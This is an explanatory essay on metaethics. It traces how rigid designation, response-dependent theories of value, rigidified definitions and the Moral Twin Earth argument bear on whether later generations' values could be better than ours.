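# "Better" by Our Own Values: Rigid Designation in Metaethics, Later Generations' Values and Moral Progress

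## How a word can keep its reference when the facts change (1970–1980)

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true, rather than which acts are right. People in earlier centuries valued things that we do not, and people in later centuries will probably not value some things that we do. One problem in metaethics is whether our descendants' values could be better than ours, and by what measure.

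Some philosophers and writers answer that the measure can only be the one we already use. On their view, the word "right" picks out a single standard, which present human values track, and we still refer to that standard when we talk about people who live by another. Later values are better only if they do better by that standard, not because they came later or outcompeted ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, defended a version of this view in 2008.

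The main objection is that the view makes moral progress impossible. Most people today think the abolition of slavery improved on the slaveholders' morals. But a slaveholder who reasoned the same way could have judged the abolitionists' values by his own and found them worse. If he would have been mistaken, the critics ask, why should we trust the same reasoning when we judge our descendants' values?

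The dispute is mostly about terminal values, the things people value for their own sake. A patient values a medicine for the sake of health, and may value health for its own sake. If a later generation learns that the medicine does not work and stops valuing it, the improvement is easy to explain, because both generations want health and the later one knows better how to get it. A generation that stopped valuing health would be harder to judge, because the value used to judge the first change would itself have changed.

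The claim that "right" keeps its reference while values change is about how a word works. Philosophers of language developed the tools for making this claim in the 1970s, using planets, sticks and water as examples.

### Names, descriptions and the king's arm

In lectures given in 1970 and published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the American philosopher Saul Kripke called a term a rigid designator if it designates the same object in every possible world. A possible world here is only a way things might have gone. Kripke warned against imagining it as a distant country seen through a telescope. Instead, we stipulate what we are talking about and then ask what might have happened to it.

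"George Washington" and "the first president of the United States" designate the same man. If Washington had declined the office and John Jay had taken it, "the first president" would designate Jay in that situation, so the description is not rigid. The name would still designate Washington, which is why we can say of him that he would have stayed on his farm. Kripke's example was Richard Nixon. Someone else could have been the US president in 1970, but nobody other than Nixon could have been Nixon, although he could have had another name.

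Descendants live in the future of the actual situation, not in a merely imagined one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* extends the idea of rigid designation to times. "Hesperus", an old name for Venus, designates Venus on every night of the year. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" designates Venus on most nights and a comet on any night when a comet outshines it. Some philosophers urge caution about the analogy between times and worlds, but the two expressions clearly differ in this way.

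Kripke distinguished two things a definition can do. It can give the meaning of a term, or it can only fix the reference, that is, determine what the term refers to without becoming part of what it means. In his example, someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick, S, at a certain time. Kripke thought it was still not a necessary truth that S was one metre long at that time, because if somebody had heated the stick beforehand, it would have been longer than a metre. The speaker used an accidental fact about a length, that a stick happened to have it, to pick out that length. After that, "one metre" designates the length rigidly, unlike "the length of S". Oddly, the speaker then knows without measuring that S was one metre long, even though this might have been false.

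The yard illustrates the same point with a person as the standard. By the traditional story, which Kripke repeated with some hesitation, the yard was the distance from King Henry I's nose to the tip of his outstretched finger. Someone with no other standard for the yard can still say that if an accident had shortened the King's arm, that distance would have been less than a yard, and need not say that the yard would have been shorter.

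Kripke's treatment of light comes closer still to the case of values, because we identify light by a human response, as whatever affects our eyes so as to let us see. If everyone had been blind, Kripke argued, light would still have existed, but people would have been unable to see it. If sound waves gave some creatures exactly the visual impressions that light gives us, he would say that they were sensitive to sound in the way we are sensitive to light, not that sound was light in their world.

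The view about values gives moral approval the role that sight plays in this example. Our approval would help to settle what "right" refers to, but creatures who approved of cruelty would not make cruelty right, just as creatures who see by sound would not turn sound into light. So far this is only a parallel. Light is a physical phenomenon that existed before anyone had eyes, and a moral sceptic would question whether anything comparable underlies moral approval.

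### Water and the stuff on Twin Earth

The example that metaethics borrowed most often is water. People first identified water by its feel, its look and perhaps its taste, and chemists later discovered that it is H2O. Kripke argued that a substance with the same look and feel but a different atomic structure would be fool's water, comparable to fool's gold. If such a substance had filled the lakes, water would still have been H2O, and the lakes would have held something other than water. So on Kripke's account, "water is H2O" is true in every possible world, even though it took a scientific discovery to establish.

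Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, reached a similar position independently. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth and even has English speakers, but where the liquid they call "water" has a long, complicated chemical formula that he shortened to XYZ. XYZ fills the seas there and falls as rain. In a longer version of the story, *The Meaning of 'Meaning'*, Putnam (1975) added that it tastes like water and quenches thirst. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets, but would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

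Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. He called a typical English speaker on Earth Oscar1 and his counterpart on Twin Earth Oscar2. The two could be exact duplicates, alike in every thought and feeling, but Putnam held that Oscar1's word "water" would still refer to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ. Meanings, as he put it, "just ain't in the head", because what the word refers to depends partly on the liquid in the speaker's surroundings.

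He described the choice as one between two rules for "water". Let W be any possible world, and suppose a speaker explains the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water".

- World-relative rule: for every W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff the speaker points to in W.
- Rigid rule: for every W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff the speaker points to in the actual world.

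The two rules differ only in their last phrase. Under the world-relative rule, XYZ is water in any world where people point to XYZ, but under the rigid rule, which Putnam accepted, it is not water in any world.

Not every word is rigid, and "polite" seems not to be. If custom had been different, different behaviour would have been polite, and nobody suspects that politeness has a hidden nature that would have stayed the same. Much of the dispute about later generations depends on whether "right" is more like "water" or more like "polite". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes an old family of theories that treat moral facts as conventions, no more mysterious than facts about law or manners. These theories are hard to reconcile with the common belief that the basic principles of morality are universal, because conventions differ from place to place and come and go.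 That belief is a reason to look for a rigid reading of "right", but it may be false, so it does not establish one.

Putnam's story also shows that people can misapply a word whose reference is fixed. An English speaker of 1750, shown a glass of XYZ, might well have called it water. He would have been wrong by his own standard, because he meant the same liquid as the one in the lakes and rivers around him. Chemists who later refused to call XYZ water were applying the word more accurately, not changing its meaning. Similarly, someone who thinks that "right" picks out a fixed standard can accept that some of the moral judgements people make now may be mistaken. A later generation could correct them, as the chemists corrected earlier speakers.

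The example of water also helped metaethicists answer an argument that the British philosopher G. E. Moore had made at the start of the twentieth century. Moore argued that goodness could not be a natural property, such as pleasantness, because a person who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good, but not whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. His critics replied that one can also sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though it is, so two different thoughts can be about the same thing. A theory may therefore identify rightness with a property that ordinary speakers have never heard of, provided it does not claim to report what the word means.

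This account may depend on water having a hidden nature. According to the preprint *Externalism without Essentialism*, Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's claims about necessity and essence, and his verdict about Twin Earth loses its support without them. The problem is harder for moral words. Water's chemical structure keeps the reference of "water" fixed when the lakes change, but a theorist who wants the reference of "right" to be equally fixed has to say what fixes it.

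### How many legs would a dog have?

An old riddle, often credited to Abraham Lincoln, asks how many legs a dog would have if we called a tail a leg. The traditional answer is four, not the five that many people give, because calling a tail a leg does not make it one.

The riddle is about dogs in a situation where people use the word "leg" for tails as well as legs. The person asking it speaks our English, in which "leg" does not cover tails. The dogs' bodies have not changed, so each still has four legs and a tail. But the sentence "dogs have five legs" would be true as those people use it, because it would mean that dogs have five things that are either legs or tails.

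Kripke made the general point in reply to people who had misunderstood him. He called a term rigid if, as we use it, it stands for the same thing when we talk about other possible situations, whatever people in those situations would use it for. "Two plus two equals four" is still necessarily true even though people might have used those words to mean that seven is even. Similarly, we can describe in English a world in which everyone speaks German.

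A moral version of the riddle is whether cruelty would be right if everyone approved of it. On the rigid reading, this supposition changes people's attitudes and perhaps their use of the word "right", but not what we are asking about when we use the word ourselves, so answering yes is the same mistake as counting five legs.

Philosophers have used similar reasoning against other views that make some part of reality depend on human practice, but not everyone accepts it. In *Counterconventional Conditionals*, Einheuser (2006) took as her example the view that our concepts determine what exists by how they divide up the world. An opponent objects that this view absurdly implies there would have been no mountains in Africa if our conventions had been suitably different. Einheuser tried to show how such views can be stated to avoid this kind of objection. In *Against Conventional Wisdom*, Kocurek,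 Jerzak and Rudolph (2020) went further and denied that we always judge imagined situations by our actual linguistic conventions. They argued that some expressions shift which conventions apply, especially when speakers are negotiating how to use a word. The sentence "if we kept the old definition, Pluto would be a planet" sounds true, and it does not imply that definitions affect the solar system.

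So "five" is a defensible answer to the riddle if the speaker is trying out a new use of "leg". A defender of the fixed standard should admit that the same holds for "right". Someone who says "if we all approved of cruelty, cruelty would be right" may be trying out a new use of the word. But then she has told us how people would talk, and has not yet given us a reason to think better of cruelty.

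In "Demonstratives", written in 1977 and published in 1989, the American philosopher David Kaplan distinguished the context in which someone utters a word from the circumstance they use it to describe. Suppose Ann says "I might have been a sailor". The context settles that "I" refers to Ann. The circumstance is a life in which Ann went to sea, and her remark is about Ann in that life, whoever is speaking there. If Bob says the same words, "I" refers to Bob. The reference of "I" therefore varies with the speaker, but each use keeps its reference across the situations the speaker describes. Putnam thought that "water" had a hidden element of this kind, since it refers to whatever is the same liquid as the water around here.

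The distinction between context and circumstance applies to a descendant in the year 2500. When we say that she acts wrongly, the context is ours and the circumstance is hers, so we are judging her by our standard. When she says that she acts rightly, the context is hers. If the reference of "right" depends on the speaker's community, as the reference of "water" depends on the speaker's planet, her word may refer to a different standard, and what she says may be true. If it doesn't depend on the community, she is using our standard and may be misapplying it. Rigidity alone doesn't determine which is the case, because it concerns what happens after a context has fixed the reference.

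### Adams on the word "wrong"

An early application to ethics came from the philosophy of religion. Divine command theorists hold that acts are wrong because God forbids them. They had long faced a problem from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, which asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If God forbids cruelty because God knows it to be wrong, its wrongness does not come from the command. If there is no prior standard, it may be unclear what gives the command its authority. A further problem is that atheists use the word "wrong" perfectly well, so it can hardly mean "forbidden by God".

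Robert Merrihew Adams, an American philosopher, took up the problem about language in "Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again" (1979). He gave up the claim that "wrong" means "contrary to God's commands" and argued instead that wrongness is the property of being contrary to the commands of a loving God, just as water is H2O. An atheist can then use the word correctly without knowing what wrongness is, as Oscar1 could ask for water without having heard of hydrogen. Adams held that the identity, like the chemical one, is necessary if true, and that nobody could learn it just by reflecting on the word's meaning.

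Adams specified a loving God to answer the objection that cruelty would become a duty if God commanded it for its own sake. He could reply that a loving God would not command this, and that wrongness depends only on the commands of a loving God. His theory then requires that a loving God exist, which the comparison with water cannot show, and it needs an explanation of why love should give commands their authority. Still, the theory implies that a later society's approval of theft would not make theft permissible, because "wrong" does not refer to human approval.

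## Defining value by the responses people actually have (1980–2003)

Adams relied on a loving God to fix what "wrong" refers to. A philosopher who does without God needs something else to fix the reference, and the usual candidate is human responses, such as approving of kindness, resenting betrayal or wanting some things more than others. On a response-dependent theory, things are valuable or right because people would respond to them in a certain way under suitable conditions.

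Philosophers took the model from colour. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, describes a response-dependent property as the property of having some other property that makes us respond in a characteristic way. A tomato is red because something in its skin makes it look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Theories of value borrow the form of this account:

x is good if and only if we would respond to x in way R under conditions C.

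R might be approval or a kind of desire, and C might be full knowledge of the facts or freedom from bias. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, explained why this form attracts philosophers. It grounds value in the concerns of creatures with minds, so it needs no mysterious property that imposes requirements on us regardless of what we care about. It also allows for mistakes, because we may not meet conditions C. We may then all approve of something bad, just as everyone in a dim room may take a red coat for a black one.

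Someone who thinks goodness has nothing to do with human responses could also accept the formula, by saying that people in good conditions respond to good things because the things are good. A response-dependent theorist holds instead that the response makes the thing good. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, compared this difference to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Vallentyne also pointed out that the formula fits anything unless we limit who counts as a responder. A thing is square if and only if a perfect detector of squareness would register it as square, yet nobody thinks squareness depends on detectors. He suggested counting only beings that actually exist, or even only human beings. The formula is then no longer trivial, but it makes value depend on what human beings happen to be like.

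### Desiring to desire

The philosophers Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston examined theories of this kind in a 1989 symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value*. A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a glass tends to break when dropped. In his paper of the same title, Lewis took R to be valuing, and held that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he did not desire it.

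For C, Lewis chose full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like for the thing to come about. Someone who wonders whether fame is a value should imagine the whole of a famous life, including the loss of privacy. So on his theory, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to desire to desire it under full imaginative acquaintance with it. These conditions don't require the person to be kind or fair. If they did, the theory would be using moral words to explain value.

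The definition also needs an account of who "we" are, which Lewis thought speakers do not settle in advance. A person who calls something a value may mean at first that all mankind would be disposed to value it. If that proves false, she can retreat to people nowadays, then to herself and her listener, and finally to herself alone. On this account, a speaker who learned that people in 2500 would be disposed differently could leave them out of "we".

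Lewis then raised a problem for his own theory. We might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value seasickness and petty sleaze above all else. The theory seems to imply that they would then have been values, which seemed wrong to Lewis.

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn made a similar objection, as reported in *Considering Dispositional Moral Realism* (Singh, 2022). He argued that if we all came to think it permissible to kill innocent children, it would not become permissible, and we would have become worse people. He thought colours were different, because if our eyes changed so that everything red looked blue, nothing would be red any more. Singh replied that a change in everyone's moral beliefs does not change the moral facts, since people can be wrong about what is valuable for creatures like them, just as they can be wrong about a colour in a poorly lit room.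 This reply works if people's beliefs change while their underlying sensibility stays the same. In Lewis's case the sensibility itself is different, and people would go on valuing sleaze even in the best conditions available.

### Adding the word "actually"

A common repair is to rigidify the definition, that is, to tie it to the responses people actually have, so that it gives the same verdict about situations in which they would respond differently. The repair follows the rigid rule that Putnam gave for "water". For every possible world W and every x:

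- Plain definition: x is a value in W if and only if the people in W would be disposed to desire to desire x under full imaginative acquaintance with it.
- Rigidified definition: x is a value in W if and only if the people in the actual world would be disposed to desire to desire x under full imaginative acquaintance with it.

Suppose that people in another possible world, the queasy world, are disposed to value seasickness. Under the plain definition, seasickness is a value there, because those people would desire to desire it after imagining it in full. Under the rigidified definition, we look at the responses of people in the actual world, even when we are talking about seasickness in the queasy one. We would not desire to desire it, so it is not a value there, and the queasy people value something worthless. The same reasoning applies to Vallentyne's example of torture for fun, which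 people might come to approve of after a mutation or a change in the atmosphere.

David Wiggins, a British philosopher, had already included "actually" in his theory in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987). As Koons quotes him, a thing is good if and only if it calls forth or makes appropriate a sentiment of approval, given "the range of propensities that we actually have". The phrase "makes appropriate" separates Wiggins from Lewis, because a thing can make approval appropriate even when nobody approves of it. Koons set aside theories that rely on what a thing merits, since they do not threaten to make morality relative. On such a theory, slavery always merited outrage, even when most people could not feel any. But "appropriate" is an evaluative word, so a theory that uses it cannot explain value to someone who does not already grasp it. Wiggins accepted this circularity. He hoped to clarify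 value by showing how it involves our feelings, not to reduce it to them.

If a definition refers to the responses people actually have but does not say when, it leaves open whether our descendants' responses count, because their dispositions will be as actual as ours. To judge our descendants by our responses, we have to fix a time as well as a world. Vallentyne described a version that does this: when a speaker calls an act wrong, the truth of her claim depends on how the members of her society would respond to the act, at the time and in the world in which she speaks.

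Suppose that people in 2500 bring back slavery and approve of it. If we call this wrong, our responses, not theirs, determine whether our claim is true. *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* begins with the conviction that slavery would stay immoral even if everyone came to accept it, and this result preserves that conviction. But someone in 2500 who calls slavery permissible speaks in her own context, so her claim may be true.

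### Two ways of supposing that we were different

Lewis thought that this repair, rigidifying, makes the worry harder to express but does not remove it. The people of the queasy world might use the word "value" by the same rule as we do, for whatever they are actually disposed to value. Their word "actually" would refer to their world, so they would speak truly if they said that seasickness is a value.

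A piece of logic published nine years earlier makes the point exact. Smith cited Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone, who wrote in 1980 about two notions of necessity, among the sources of this kind of repair. Their idea was to judge a sentence at a pair of worlds (a, w), where a is the world we treat as actual and w is the world we are describing. "Actually p" is true at (a, w) if and only if p is true at (a, a). The word "actually" therefore takes us back from the world described to the one we treat as actual. There are then two ways in which a sentence can be true come what may:

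- It is necessary in the ordinary sense if it is true at (a, w) for every w, while a stays fixed.
- It is "fixedly actually" true if it is true at (a, a) for every a, so that it holds whichever world turns out to be the actual one.

The sentence "it is raining if and only if it is actually raining" is true whichever world is actual, but it is not necessary. If it is raining, then in a possible world where it is dry, the first half of the sentence is false, but the second half is still true because it is about the weather in the actual world.

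Applied to the sentence "seasickness is a value", the method gives these results:

| World treated as actual | World described | Plain definition | Rigidified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | Ours | False | False |
| Ours | Queasy | True | False |
| Queasy | Ours | False | True |
| Queasy | Queasy | True | True |

The repair removes the verdict Lewis disliked when we treat our own world as actual and describe the queasy one. But the two definitions agree whenever we describe the same world that we treat as actual. If the actual world had turned out to be the queasy one, "seasickness is a value" would have been true on both definitions.

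Lewis was right about the logic, but it is less clear that the result is a problem. People on Twin Earth speak truly when they call XYZ "water", and nobody concludes from this that the nature of water is a matter of opinion. Some philosophers accept the same result for morality. The blog post *Moral Judgments, 2Dism, and Attitudinal Commitments* (2011) quotes the abstract of a paper by Tim Henning, who held that moral terms rigidly pick out objective properties when we describe counterfactual worlds, but that which properties they pick out depends on how the actual world turns out. He thought this preserved the realist's conviction that moral facts do not depend on our attitudes.

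The comparison with water is incomplete, however, because people use the word "value" to decide what to pursue and what to bring up their children to care about. Once a visitor from Earth calls the other liquid XYZ, she and her hosts can agree about everything, and nobody has to stop drinking it. If we told the queasy people that seasickness is not a value, they could agree that it is not one in our sense and go on as before. They followed the same rule as we did and reached a different result, so the rule gives neither side a reason to prefer its own. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later made a related objection using a story about a Moral Twin Earth.

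So the rigidified definition gives the acceptable answer that seasickness would not have been valuable had we been different. Lewis's worry is why our dispositions should have this authority when those of people who value seasickness do not, and adding "actually" to the definition does not explain that. He concluded that, strictly speaking, genuine values would have to meet a condition that nothing can meet, although we may loosely call the things that come closest "values".

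### What is left of the response

Vallentyne argued instead that a rigidified theory is no longer really response-dependent. Suppose that the people whose responses count disapprove of an act exactly when it fails to maximise happiness. Then "wrong" refers to failure to maximise happiness, in every world and at every time. Their disapproval only helps us pick out this feature, as "the clear stuff that flows in rivers" helps us pick out H2O. In Kripke's terms, human response fixes the reference of "wrong" but is not part of what wrongness is. Vallentyne called this a form of objectivism.

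This is close to the view that "right" picks out a fixed standard. But the argument depends on a broad idea of what counts as a feature. People may disapprove of cruelty, broken promises and insults to the dead, which may have nothing in common except that people disapprove of them. Vallentyne allowed for this by counting any list of features joined by "or" as a feature too, and granted that such a list need not correspond to any division in nature.

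This gives value a weaker kind of objectivity than water has, because the cases need not share a hidden structure. If wrongness is a list, the list stays the same when people's responses change, but only the responses explain why these items are on it. The responses are also the only guide to whether a new practice belongs there.

### Leningrad and Berlin

Smith, an Australian philosopher, thought that arbitrariness is what troubles people in such cases. He began from an example by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. During the German siege, the people of Leningrad were not disturbed by the thought that only their fellow citizens' devotion to the city protected them from the Germans, and that those citizens might not have felt it. Foot asked why people should not care about liberty and justice in the same way, without supposing that reason requires them to.

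Smith answered that a citizen of Leningrad can happily admit that he would have loved Berlin if he had grown up there. He may dislike Berliners, but it would be absurd for him to disapprove of them for loving Berlin, as if they had made a mistake. If caring about justice were like this, we could dislike people who cared only for themselves, and they could dislike us, but neither side could think the other was wrong.

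Smith also rejected a reply very close to the repair. Someone might say that their concern for justice is not an ordinary preference, because they dislike the person they would be in a world where they cared nothing for justice. But that other person dislikes them just as much. Smith found each attitude peculiar when set beside the other, and thought that we can take our own side only if we believe we have a justification for it.

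Smith tried to supply the justification with his own theory. He proposed that an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it if she deliberated in accordance with certain principles of reason. His example was a principle of limited altruism, on which, if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is desirable, other things being equal. If this is a valid principle of reason, a person who sees that she could help and has no desire to is making a mistake, like someone who wants an end but not the means to it. All rational creatures who reasoned correctly would then come to desire the same things. Smith would not need the word "actually", because the queasy people and the people of 2500 would be subject to the same principles as we are, and either generation could correct the other.

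The weak point is the assumption that such principles exist. Foot was sceptical, and Lewis thought it would not help to "juggle terms" by calling the disposition to value genuine values a part of rationality. A man who is indifferent to other people's pain may have no false beliefs and never contradict himself, so it is hard to say what his error is. Smith replied that we cannot justify the rules of arithmetic from outside either, yet we do not think them arbitrary. But people who deny that 7 + 5 is 12 soon find that this conflicts with their other beliefs and their counting, and the indifferent man need not face any such conflict. Smith admitted that if no such principles are valid, every judgement that an act is right is strictly speaking false. In that case he would consider changing our idea of rightness, perhaps to a relative one.

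### The myth of the innocent disposition

A theorist could hope for agreement without claiming that reason requires it. Koons observed that the repair leaves open whether actual people's dispositions would converge under ideal conditions. If they would not, the theory still makes value relative, since actual people differ. He then gave the theorist's reply, suggested by a referee, that although people's responses differ now, they might not differ under ideal conditions, where nobody is ignorant or unimaginative.

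Koons objected that upbringing and moral commitments shape people's dispositions themselves. The reply assumes instead that everyone has the same dispositions underneath their moral opinions, so that ideal conditions would clear the opinions away and produce the same verdict in everyone. Koons called this assumption "the myth of the innocent disposition". A person committed to animal rights who knew all the facts and had imagined them fully would probably condemn eating animals, while someone else with the same knowledge and imagination might see nothing wrong in killing them painlessly for food.

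Koons rejected two ways of avoiding this problem. If people entered ideal conditions with no moral commitments, he thought, their responses would be too crude to yield a complete morality. The theory also cannot require them to have the correct commitments, because it is supposed to explain which moral beliefs are correct.

A slaveholder brought up to despise the people he owned might change his mind if he fully imagined their lives, or he might imagine every detail and still feel the contempt he was taught. In the second case we would want to discount his response as corrupted by his upbringing, but a response-dependent theorist cannot call it corrupt without appealing to a moral truth that does not come from responses. The same problem arises when the theorist has to say why some conditions for responding are better than others. Koons cited Hallvard Lillehammer's argument that explaining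 this in terms of responses leads to either a regress or a circle. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* adds that these theorists usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since questioned the authority of idealised values more generally.

Koons overstated one step. He wrote that people will respond alike under ideal conditions only if they have the same dispositions, which requires the same prior moral commitments. But people with different commitments can come to respond alike. Two neighbours may begin with opposite opinions of a family down the road and agree after a year of living near them, because what they saw mattered more than their earlier opinions. The argument therefore shows that a theorist cannot guarantee agreement by the way they define ideal conditions, but not that people would disagree under those conditions. Nobody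 has been in a state of full imaginative acquaintance, so we cannot check whether people in that state would agree.

Some disagreement may be tolerable. On Vallentyne's version, an act is permissible if all the responders would approve of it, impermissible if all would disapprove, and neither if they are divided. He thought a theory could be acceptable with a few such cases, perhaps including some forms of affirmative action, but not with very many. If the responders included slaveholders whose contempt remained unshaken, slavery would also be neither permissible nor impermissible.

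Koons's own solution was to separate how morality arises from what makes moral claims true. He thought that creatures with no concern for each other would never have developed a morality, so some benevolence has to come first. But once people care about each other, they can work out rules against cruelty, and those rules might be correct because they serve everyone's well-being or autonomy. A later generation that had lost its sympathy for slaves would then be wrong about slavery, whatever it felt. This also avoids the problem of choosing the right responders, but it does not explain why "right" should refer to well-being or autonomy and not to some other aim a community might adopt.

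## Whether communities with different standards can disagree (1988–2016)

The American philosopher Richard Boyd had already offered an answer to the question that Koons left open. He thought that human well-being has shaped how people use moral words and so has given those words their reference. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd defended the view that moral statements are true or false largely independently of our moral opinions. He was also a moral naturalist, which by the narrower definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* is someone who holds that there are objective moral facts and that they are natural facts.

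### What regulates the word "good"

Kripke's speaker fixes the length of a metre once, by pointing to a stick. Boyd thought reference depends on a continuing connection between a word and a kind of thing. Roughly, a term refers to a kind if there are causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. With "water", for example, people can recognise the liquid in easy cases, pass on mostly true beliefs about it, and defer to chemists in hard cases. In Boyd's phrase, the kind regulates the use of the term.

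The regulation can be loose. Boyd pointed out that Newton's followers were badly wrong about the structure of space and time but were still talking about mass and energy.

He suggested that the moral use of "good" is regulated in the same way by a group of human goods, which satisfy important human needs. They include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. He thought that, in moderation, these goods support each other. He compared goodness with health, which consists of many conditions that tend to occur together because some of them help to maintain the others. Mutual respect and political democracy probably help to hold the goods together. On this account, an act or policy is good to the extent that it fosters the goods or the conditions that hold them together.

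Vallentyne had allowed wrongness to be a list of things with nothing in common except that people disapprove of them. The items on Boyd's list belong together because of how human beings and their societies work, whether or not anyone has noticed, so people can discover that something belongs on it. Boyd thought that nobody could have understood what democracy contributes to human life before the first limited democracies existed, and that people needed the experience of limited democracy to see how peculiar slavery was.

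In the sixteenth century many people believed that kings ruled by divine right. A critic could say that the interests of kings and aristocrats, rather than human well-being, regulated this talk of rights. Boyd agreed that those interests explain the doctrine, but he argued that kings could benefit from talk of rights only because people often enough used such words in connection with real human needs. Similarly, racist theories of intelligence could help justify oppression only because "intelligence" already referred to something that people recognised in other contexts. So a word can keep its reference while powerful people misuse it.

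### Moral Twin Earth

The American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a story in the early 1990s to test theories like Boyd's. In their statement of Boyd's theory, each moral term rigidly designates the one natural property that causally regulates how humans use the term.

Moral Twin Earth has the same geography as Earth, and its people use the words "right", "wrong", "good" and "bad" to evaluate actions, persons and institutions. According to the summary in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, they also use these words to reason about well-being, as we do. They are normally inclined to do what they call right, and they take such questions very seriously. Horgan and Timmons supposed that our use of these words is regulated by a consequentialist property, roughly that of having the best results for everyone, while the twins' use is regulated by a deontological property,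 roughly that of keeping to certain duties whatever the results. Horgan and Timmons attributed this difference to psychology, since the twins feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily.

Suppose a doctor could spare a dying man fear by telling him a lie that would harm nobody. A doctor from Earth says the lie would be right, and a doctor from Moral Twin Earth says it would not. On the causal theory, the first means that the lie would have the best results and the second means that it would break a duty, so both claims are true and they do not conflict. The doctors are like two people who argue about whether there is money in the bank when one of them means the side of a river.

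In Putnam's story, which has the same structure, the visitors conclude that the word means something else. Horgan and Timmons thought that visitors to Moral Twin Earth would find it far more natural to say that the twins have different moral beliefs, and would go on arguing about the lie. They concluded that the causal theory is false of moral words. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) argued that a realist who keeps the theory, and so treats "good" and "right" like the natural-kind terms of science, ends up a relativist, because "right" then refers to a different property on each planet.

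The British philosopher R. M. Hare had told a similar story in 1952, in which a missionary among cannibals finds that they apply their word for "good" to people who collect many scalps. We would say that the missionary disagrees with them about who is good, although the two sides apply their words to different people. Hare took this to show that the word is mainly used to commend. Horgan and Timmons's version is harder for the naturalist to answer, because the two sides still seem to disagree even when the naturalist is allowed a modern theory of reference. In a survey of these debates, McPherson counted their argument and Moore's open question argument as the two most influential objections to realist accounts of what moral words mean.

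### From a twin planet to a later century

Our descendants in the year 2500 can take the place of the twins. Suppose they have gradually come to feel more guilt and less sympathy, until a deontological property regulates their use of "right". If a doctor of our time defends the lie in a memoir, and a reader in 2500 notes in the margin that the lie was wrong, then on the causal theory she has not contradicted him. We may speak truly when we predict that our descendants' morals will be worse than ours, and they may also speak truly when they say that ours were worse than theirs, because "worse" will have changed its reference too.

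Unlike the twins, our descendants will have learned "right" through an unbroken line of speakers going back to us. This doesn't guarantee that its reference stays the same. The British philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which apparently once named part of the African mainland and now names an island, although each generation learned the name from earlier speakers. Boyd's theory allows for such changes because it makes reference depend on what regulates a word's use over time. If the reference of "right" changed gradually, there would be no particular year in which the word acquired its new reference.

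In an addendum to his paper, Boyd suggested another way a moral word could survive change. Biologists count a species as the same species while its defining features slowly change. Boyd thought the cluster of goods that defines moral goodness has a similar history, so the properties that make things good may vary over time while "good" keeps the same definition. People in 2500 could then be talking about goodness, as we are, even if it included different things by then.

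A defender of the fixed standard would find this too generous. Suppose people gradually lose the need for friendship, and it drops out of the cluster. On Boyd's revised account, friendship may no longer be part of goodness in 2500, and we can't object by appealing to today's cluster. Keeping a single definition therefore doesn't fix the standard by itself. The defender must add that the cluster in our own time settles what is good at every other time.

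Boyd admitted that his theory is optimistic, since it assumes that the human goods support each other. If they do not, he wrote, there could be two stable ways of balancing them, each of which neglects some goods that matter, and human nature might prevent anyone from combining the two. A community that gives one need a prominent place will bring up children who feel that need more strongly, so its morality will partly create the needs it serves. Arguments between the two communities would then rest on a confusion, because their moral words would refer partly to one balance and partly to the other. Boyd regarded this as a defeat for moral realism in the ordinary sense. But he insisted that each community would still be investigating facts that did not depend on its theories, because teaching would affect people's needs through ordinary causal processes.

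The two communities could also be people living in different centuries. If we taught our children to value independence above loyalty, and each generation did the same, people in 2500 might need independence more than we do. They could be right about what serves them and still value loyalty too little by our standard.

*Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth* (Holland 2001) extends the same objection to theories that define value by human responses. If "good" applies to whatever we would approve of under suitable conditions, and people elsewhere are disposed to approve of different things, each community's word refers to what its own members would approve of. The two communities then do not disagree when one calls something good and the other denies it. Adding "actually" to the definition does not restore the disagreement, since the other community can add it too.

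Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, replied that Holland's argument works only against theories that define moral value directly by responses, and not against response-dependent accounts of more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, from which a theorist could build morality. This approach seems promising for disputes with later generations, since people in 2500 are more likely to dislike pain and want to avoid death than to share our opinion about comforting lies. But a theorist who defines wrongness by harm still has to explain why harm matters in the way it does, and a community that shared our idea of harm could still give it less weight.

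### Folk morality now and after debate

Boyd thought that the world regulates our use of moral words, largely without our knowing how. Frank Jackson gave our opinions a larger role in fixing what those words mean. In *Moral Functionalism*, he and Pettit drew on a theory about words for mental states. On that theory, "pain" gets its meaning from its place in folk psychology, the everyday network of beliefs that injuries cause pain, that pain makes people cry out, and so on. They held that moral words similarly get their meanings from their places in folk morality, our everyday network of moral beliefs.

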